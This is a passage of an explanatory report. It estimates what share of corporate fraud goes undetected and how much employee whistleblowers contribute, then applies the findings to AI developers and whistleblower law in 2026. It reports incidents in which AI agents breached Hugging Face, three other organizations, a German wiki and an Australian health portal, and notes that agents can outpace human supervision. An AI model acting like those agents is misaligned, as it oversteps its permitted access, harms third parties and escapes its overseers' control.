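Let F be the proportion of companies that committed fraud, and assume that it was the same in both groups. If d is the detection likelihood in normal conditions, investigators will find frauds at a proportion F × d of the other companies. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the proportion there is simply F. Dividing the first rate by the second removes F, which nobody can observe separately:

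d = (F × d) ÷ F = rate at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients.

The researchers did this for four measures of misconduct. The number of cases in each group follows from the totals and ratios they report.

| Measure | Cases at 353 former Andersen clients | Cases at 2,404 other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
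| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

For corrected accounts, for example, 4.9 ÷ 14.4 = 0.34.

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but would probably miss a secret price-fixing deal. Combining these two measures gives a detection likelihood of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. The headline that only a third of corporate frauds are detected comes from this estimate.

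The headline estimate depends mostly on corrected accounts, which supply 168 of its 189 cases, and a correction isn't necessarily a fraud. The interval is also somewhat too narrow. It matches the interval you get by treating all 189 cases as separate events, but one scandal can count under both measures. Combining all four measures gives a slightly higher likelihood of 0.38.

### How many companies commit fraud?

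In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of large listed US companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection likelihood gives an estimate for all such frauds, found or not:

3.39 ÷ 0.332 = 10.2 percent.

The confidence interval for the 10 percent estimate runs from 7 to 14 percent. The calculation takes the number of frauds from class actions but the detection likelihood from the other two measures. With the class actions' own likelihood of 0.47, the result would be about 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower likelihood from the other measures because the scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed many frauds that didn't involve the accounts. That is plausible, but the 10 percent then depends on a judgment as well as on the data.

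Other methods give estimates as high or higher. In a survey that the study cites, 169 finance chiefs estimated that 18 percent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. A statistical model of chief executives' behavior suggests that 73 percent manipulate their accounts and that the likelihood of detection is only 6 percent. These studies define misconduct differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

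### Did Andersen's clients commit more fraud?

If Andersen's clients were already committing fraud more often than other companies, some of the extra cases reflect extra fraud rather than better detection, and the estimated detection likelihood is too low. For example, if they had committed fraud 50 percent more often, the true likelihood would be 0.50 instead of 0.33.

Dyck and colleagues found no clear difference in fraud between Andersen's clients and other companies in the years before Andersen collapsed. Between 1998 and 2000, 7.0 percent of Andersen's clients had a securities fraud case, compared with 8.5 percent of other companies. But a lax auditor could have left more of its clients' frauds hidden, so detected cases alone can't show whether Andersen's clients committed more fraud. The researchers also used scores that estimate the risk of manipulation from a company's published figures,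 whether or not anyone has found a fraud. On one of these scores, 32 percent of Andersen's clients and 41 percent of other companies exceeded the warning level. The gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for industry and finances.

Studies disagree about the quality of Andersen's audits. *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* found no overall evidence that they were worse than those of its four largest rivals between 1992 and 2001. *Comparing the Auditor Quality of Arthur Andersen* compared the five firms by the legal actions against them in three periods from 1996 to 2004. Andersen did as well as its rivals in the first period but worse in the other two. The last period includes the aftermath of Enron, when anyone with a grievance against Andersen had a reason to sue. Andersen's worse record in the middle period is harder to dismiss, though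 poor audits don't prove that the clients were dishonest.

Dyck and colleagues also repeated their comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. If Andersen's former clients had a lasting tendency toward fraud, they should still have had more cases. But their rates of corrected accounts and SEC enforcement were close to those of other companies. For class actions, the other companies' rate was 63 percent of the former clients' rate. This gap could be due to chance, but with only 53 cases, the true figure could also be the 47 percent measured during the period of scrutiny. So the test is stronger evidence against a lasting difference in accounting problems than in securities fraud in general.

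The later years also give some evidence against the objection that the scrutiny only made people find frauds sooner. If so, the number of frauds found at the other companies should have caught up after 2003, and it didn't clearly do so.

The smallest sample also gives the least stable estimate. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, the likelihood rose from 0.29 to 0.59 for frauds that auditors helped expose, but only from 0.34 to 0.36 for corrected accounts.

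### Did the scrutiny expose everything?

The scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some frauds. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of these clients followed their audit partner to another firm. Among the new auditors, according to CFA Institute's *Audit Reporting of Big 4 versus Non–Big 4 Auditors* (2014), the four largest firms reported more cautiously on former Andersen clients than on their other clients, while smaller firms reported less cautiously.

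If some frauds at the former clients stayed hidden, the true detection likelihood is below 0.33. It is also below 0.33 if Enron made people more watchful at the other companies too, because fraud there would then have been detected more often than normal in those years. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate of the undetected share a lower bound.

That claim depends on the two groups having been equally honest and on the extra cases being genuine fraud. A new auditor can blame its predecessor for any correction, and may insist on changing a borderline estimate that another auditor would accept. Such corrections add cases at the former clients even if there was no more fraud there. The next table shows how much each problem would change the result, using invented error sizes.

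| If in fact... | True detection likelihood | Undetected share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The study's assumptions hold | 0.33 | 67 |
| Andersen's clients committed fraud 50% more often | 0.50 | 50 |
| A fifth of the cases at former clients were only borderline corrections | 0.41 | 59 |
| The scrutiny exposed only three quarters of the frauds | 0.25 | 75 |
| Detection at other companies was a quarter above normal | 0.27 | 73 |

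The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* gives the proportion of companies involved in fraud as "at least 10 per cent". "At least" is too firm, because two of these errors would lower the figure.

### Seventeen percent of the detections, 6 percent of the frauds

Suppose that companies commit 300 frauds, that detectors find 100 of them, and that employees find 17 of the 100. Employees have a detection share of 17 percent, but they caught only 17 of 300 frauds, or 5.7 percent. In general,

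proportion of all frauds caught = detection share × detection likelihood.

The study's interval for the likelihood that a fraud is detected gives a result between 4 and 8 percent. Using the employees' 12 percent share of all class-action frauds instead gives 4 percent.

Employees may not account for the same 17 percent share of hidden frauds. If the other 200 were found, the employees' share of all 300 could be anywhere from 6 percent, if they found none of the 200, to 72 percent, if they found all of them.

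Weighting cases by money still leaves out undetected fraud, because nobody pays a fine for it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a detected fraud costs 25 percent of the company's share value and an undetected one 11 percent. With two undetected frauds for every detected one, and companies of equal size, the undetected ones account for nearly half of the total cost. The 11 percent is a rough estimate because it comes from the weaker share returns of companies with suspicious accounts, and some of those companies were probably honest.

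### A high share from easy frauds

A detector can also have a high share because it finds frauds that others would have found anyway. Suppose 100 of the 300 frauds are easy to notice, such as bills for work nobody did, and 200 are hard to notice, such as false values for complex contracts.

| | Easy frauds | Hard frauds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by employees | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Found by short sellers | 0 | 15 | 15 |
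| Found by others | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Never found | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Of every 100 detected frauds, employees uncover 40 and short sellers 15. Suppose that auditors and customers would have found 36 of the employees' 40 a few months later if the employees had stayed silent, but that nobody else would have found the short sellers' 15. Then only 4 more frauds would stay hidden without the employees, compared with 15 without the short sellers.

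Finding a fraud a few months sooner still spares people who would have lost money in the meantime. The roles could also be reversed, with employees finding the frauds that no outsider can see. The shares would be the same in either case, so they don't show which detectors are more effective.

### What would one more whistleblower add?

An additional report is most valuable when the fraud would otherwise have stayed hidden. In the example with 17 employee cases, employees left 283 frauds unreported. Other detectors found 83 of those, and 200 stayed hidden. If another employee reports one of the 283 at random, the chance that it would otherwise have stayed hidden is 200 ÷ 283, or 71 percent. If employees had found 40 of the 100 detected frauds instead of 17, the chance would be 200 ÷ 260, or 77 percent. The value of the next report therefore depends much more on how many frauds are hidden than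 on the employees' share.

The next fraud an employee reports won't be a random one. Employees may be most likely to report fraud so blatant that an auditor would soon have noticed it, which makes the report less valuable than calculated. Or the employee may be one of three people who know about a forged contract, in which case the report could be the only way anyone else finds out.

To measure a detector's effectiveness, researchers need an event that changes one detector's activity but not the others', as in the studies of newspaper closures and unemployment benefits. Andersen's collapse doesn't meet that condition because new auditors, journalists, short sellers and boards all became more alert at once. Accounting problems came to light about three times as often at its former clients, but that result can't be credited to any one detector.

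## What do the findings imply for reporting from inside AI developers?

No study has measured what share of misconduct at AI developers is exposed by employees, so it could be higher or lower than the 12 percent in the class actions or the 24 percent in the ACFE survey. Much of what worries people about AI also isn't fraud. A developer that keeps quiet about a dangerous model commits fraud only if it deceives someone about the risk, for example by telling investors that its tests found no problems when they had found some.

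Ordinary fraud occurs in the AI industry. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, and notes that the SEC has charged two investment advisers over it. People who report AI washing can use the same laws as anyone else who reports fraud against investors. Employees are in a weaker position when a developer knows about a serious risk and no law requires the developer to disclose it.

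### Who could find a problem?

Until November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two US companies best known for the most advanced models, were both private, so short sellers could not bet against their shares and neither had to publish its accounts. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is still private. SpaceX, the parent of the developer SpaceXAI, had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Google and Meta have been listed for years.

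Anthropic's filing gives outsiders much more to examine. It shows an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. An analyst or short seller could find invented revenue in such accounts but would learn little from them about how a model behaved in a test.

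The listing also makes it easier for a hidden risk to become a fraud case. If Anthropic misleads its shareholders about a safety problem and the share price falls when the truth comes out, law firms can bring a securities class action. Deceiving private investors is also fraud, as the Theranos case showed, but a private company has no daily share price whose fall would alert lawyers.

Financial auditors check a developer's accounts but not its AI models. Illinois's SB 315 will require outside safety audits of AI developers, but only from 2028, and Congress may change the rules before then. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organizations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would also turn the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules.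 Representative Lori Trahan is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Outside checks on AI developers in the United States are mostly voluntary for now. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

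Half of the financial auditors who exposed a fraud in the class actions lost the client, and evaluators who depend on an AI developer for access may face the same pressure. These evaluators also haven't yet been the first to reveal a major incident. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, investigated the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, but published its findings in August, after the breach was public.

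Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and impose fines. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to it within 15 days, and the worst within two, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). But the Commission doesn't have to publish these reports. In September it confirmed that OpenAI had told it about an incident on a German website, but would not say when. A regulator can therefore know about an incident before the public does, and a study based on news reports would not credit the developer that reported it.

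Nolan reports that no US law requires developers to disclose such incidents. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test AI products, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to succeed. Trump had said that existing powers were adequate. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but Trump can still veto their bills.

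Government watchdogs can already test products from outside. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots and found that the safeguards of all four could fail, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier. Such tests can't reveal what happens while a company trains a model it hasn't released.

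Employees and journalists are the only two detectors that don't depend on the company being publicly listed or on a new law. But journalists need someone inside to talk to them, and contracts and fear of dismissal can keep employees quiet.

### Who revealed six episodes?

The table shows who first made six episodes public. The episodes aren't a representative sample, and most are safety incidents rather than frauds.

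| Episode | When it happened | Who first made it known | Time until it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Known from 2024 departures | A former employee and the press | Unclear |
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI for its own role | 3 days for the breach, about a week for OpenAI's role |
| Breaches of three organizations by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
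| Use of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents | From May 2026 | Outside researchers, through Reuters | 3 to 4 months |
| Access to an Australian government health portal (Medicare) by an OpenAI agent | June 2026 | Unclear | At most 4 months |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini model | Unclear | *The Wall Street Journal* | Unclear |

Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. The times are measured from the event, not from when the developer learned of it, so a long gap doesn't prove that anyone hid anything.

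The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements is the clearest case of an employee acting first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticize it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Either Hugging Face or OpenAI could be credited with detecting the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI made this finding public more than a week before July 29, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026). A researcher who credits whoever acted first would choose Hugging Face, but the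 public would have known much less if OpenAI had kept its finding to itself.

Anthropic disclosed its own case at the end of July. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, an article by US senator Blackburn (2026), mentions the disclosure alongside OpenAI's. Dyck and colleagues would probably have credited Anthropic with uncovering the case, even if an employee had first told a manager.

Outside researchers found the German wiki episode in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized activity by AI agents. They shared their report with Reuters, which published the story on September 4. Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* also cites "people familiar with the matter" who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Nolan describes these sources as OpenAI employees, but Reuters doesn't say where they worked. OpenAI denied a separate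 claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

The researchers' discovery came first, but their report alone could not show when OpenAI had learned of the activity. If the anonymous sources were employees, this is another case in which insiders contributed important information but did not make the initial discovery.

It is less clear who first revealed the Australian case. Three Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to five AI companies that an OpenAI agent had gained access to confidential data in June and that there had been no timely notice, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. They asked the companies to list all such incidents by October 2. The letter made the case better known, but the members may have learned of it from someone else's disclosure.

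An employee acted first in one of the six episodes, or 17 percent, which is coincidentally the same as employees' share of the externally detected class-action frauds. Adding or removing one episode would change employees' share of the episodes by several percentage points, and the table can't include episodes that nobody has revealed.

### Why insiders may matter more

The best argument for relying on employees is that they have information that outsiders lack. In the class actions, those with access to inside information were more likely to expose a fraud, although the estimate was uncertain. At an AI developer, the important evidence may be a test result or an internal message about a model that nobody outside has used. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, write that employees "see AI's risks first", and Legal 500 calls them "the first line of defense".

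Employees have made a similar argument. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

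The weakness of the other detectors makes each employee's report more valuable. In the earlier example of 300 frauds, employees found 17, others found 83, and 200 stayed hidden. A random fraud that employees had not reported had a 71 percent chance of never coming to light. Suppose that, at a private company with few outside checks, the other detectors find only 20 instead of 83. That chance rises to

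263 ÷ 283 = 93 percent.

Employees' share of detections would also rise, from 17 percent to 46 percent (17 of 37), even though they reported no more cases than before. A high employee share at AI developers could therefore mean that everyone else was finding very little.

Developers' own disclosures can leave gaps that insiders could fill. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The wiki episode became public later. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for broader transparency laws.

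### Why the shares may not carry over

The argument from access depends on some employee knowing what happened, as is usually the case in corporate fraud. But an AI agent can break into another company's systems without anyone at the developer planning or noticing it. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. In the wiki case, the agents left traces that outsiders could find.

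Even when people know about a problem, there may be few of them. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it outside the company, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64 percent.

If only five people know, the chance is 10 percent. A developer that limits access to its most advanced models for security reasons also reduces the number of possible whistleblowers.

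Reports about AI risk can also be harder to verify than reports of fraud. An accountant can show an investigator a forged invoice, but a researcher who thinks a future model will be dangerous may have only a forecast. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything". His warning drew wide attention, but he was predicting the future rather than exposing a hidden event. Colleagues who have seen the same evidence may honestly disagree with him, and it is not obvious how a study of detection shares would count his warning.

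The financial cost of speaking out may be higher too. Kokotajlo's shares were worth about 40 times the $50,600 salary of the median US employee. At Anthropic, most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about mid-May 2027, although employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Employees who reveal a serious problem before the restrictions end may reduce the value of shares they can't yet sell.

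Developers may also find and disclose more of their own problems than companies that commit fraud do. A company that has lied about its sales usually has strong reasons to keep lying. A developer whose agents attacked another company may want to warn others, or may expect the victim to find out anyway. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI told ABC News, "We rigorously test our safeguards internally and with external experts". It is also writing a framework for disclosing cases in which its models don't behave as intended. If developers disclose more incidents themselves, the share revealed by employees will fall.

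Because of these objections, neither 17 percent nor any other share from the fraud studies can be used as an estimate for AI developers. The objections do less to weaken the argument from access. Employees may miss what an agent does at night on someone else's server, but they are still the most likely to know that a developer has ignored a test result or published a misleading account of it, and these cases are also the closest to fraud.

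### What the law protects

The table compares three measures on AI with the SEC's reward program, which covers fraud against investors in any industry.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who can use it | What they can report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | None |
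| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before Congress | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Serious dangers, security weaknesses and breaches of federal law | None |
| EU whistleblower rules | Cover breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | None required |
| SEC program | In force since the Dodd-Frank Act | People with original information | Breaches of securities law | 10 to 30% of sanctions above $1 million |

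#### California

SB 53 protects an employee who warns of a danger only if it is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee can rarely know in advance whether a flaw would injure 5 people or 500. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may not qualify. This is a serious gap because one of employees' main advantages in exposing fraud is that they can come across evidence without looking for it.

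#### The federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who, before the Hugging Face breach, had warned the government that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

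In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley then tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defense bill's future as uncertain. If neither bill passes before the new Congress begins in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposal.

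In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups supporting the bill. He said that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages people from coming forward.

However, a ban on retaliation helps only if the employee can show why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A court might be able to settle such a dispute, but other employees can't be sure in advance how their own case would end.

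#### The European Union

EU rules forbid employers to punish people who report breaches of the AI Act, and let people report directly to the authorities. The rules protect contractors and job applicants as well as employees. But they take effect through national laws, and it is uncertain how much they would help an engineer fired by a US company in San Francisco. They also protect reports about breaches of the law, so someone who reports a danger that breaches no duty under the AI Act may not be protected.

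#### Protection without payment

None of the three AI measures offers a reward, although the evidence for rewards from healthcare and qui tam suits is stronger than the evidence for job protection from the years after 2002.

That evidence is less decisive for AI safety than for fraud. Workers filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces when higher unemployment benefits made losing a job less costly, and reporting an unsafe model may be more like reporting an unsafe workplace than reporting false accounts. This gives some reason to expect SB 53, the federal bill and the EU rules to help. But unemployment benefits replace part of a salary, and an AI researcher may have far more to lose in shares.

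The simplified formula based on Leder-Luis's model shows how large a case would have to be for a reward to make up for such a loss. Suppose that a whistleblower stands to lose $2 million, has an 18.5 percent chance of success, and would receive 20 percent of the money recovered. The reward covers the loss on average only if the recovery exceeds

$2 million ÷ (0.20 × 0.185) = $54 million.

For an ordinary employee, the same calculation gave $3.1 million.

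Rewards in qui tam suits come from the money the government recovers, and there is nothing to recover when a risk hasn't yet harmed anyone. Lawmakers could instead pay whistleblowers part of the fine. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so even 30 percent of the largest fine for one violation would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked.

Fines under the EU's AI Act could support much larger rewards, since they can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Three percent of that alone is about $1 billion, and a tenth of such a fine would be about $100 million. But the EU rules don't require governments to pay whistleblowers, and the Commission may never impose a fine that large.

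The SEC's program could already reward an employee of an AI developer who shows that the company misled its investors about a dangerous model, if the SEC then wins sanctions above $1 million. This applies to private companies as well as listed ones, because securities law forbids both from deceiving investors. An employee who reported the same danger would receive no reward if the company had told investors nothing false or misleading.
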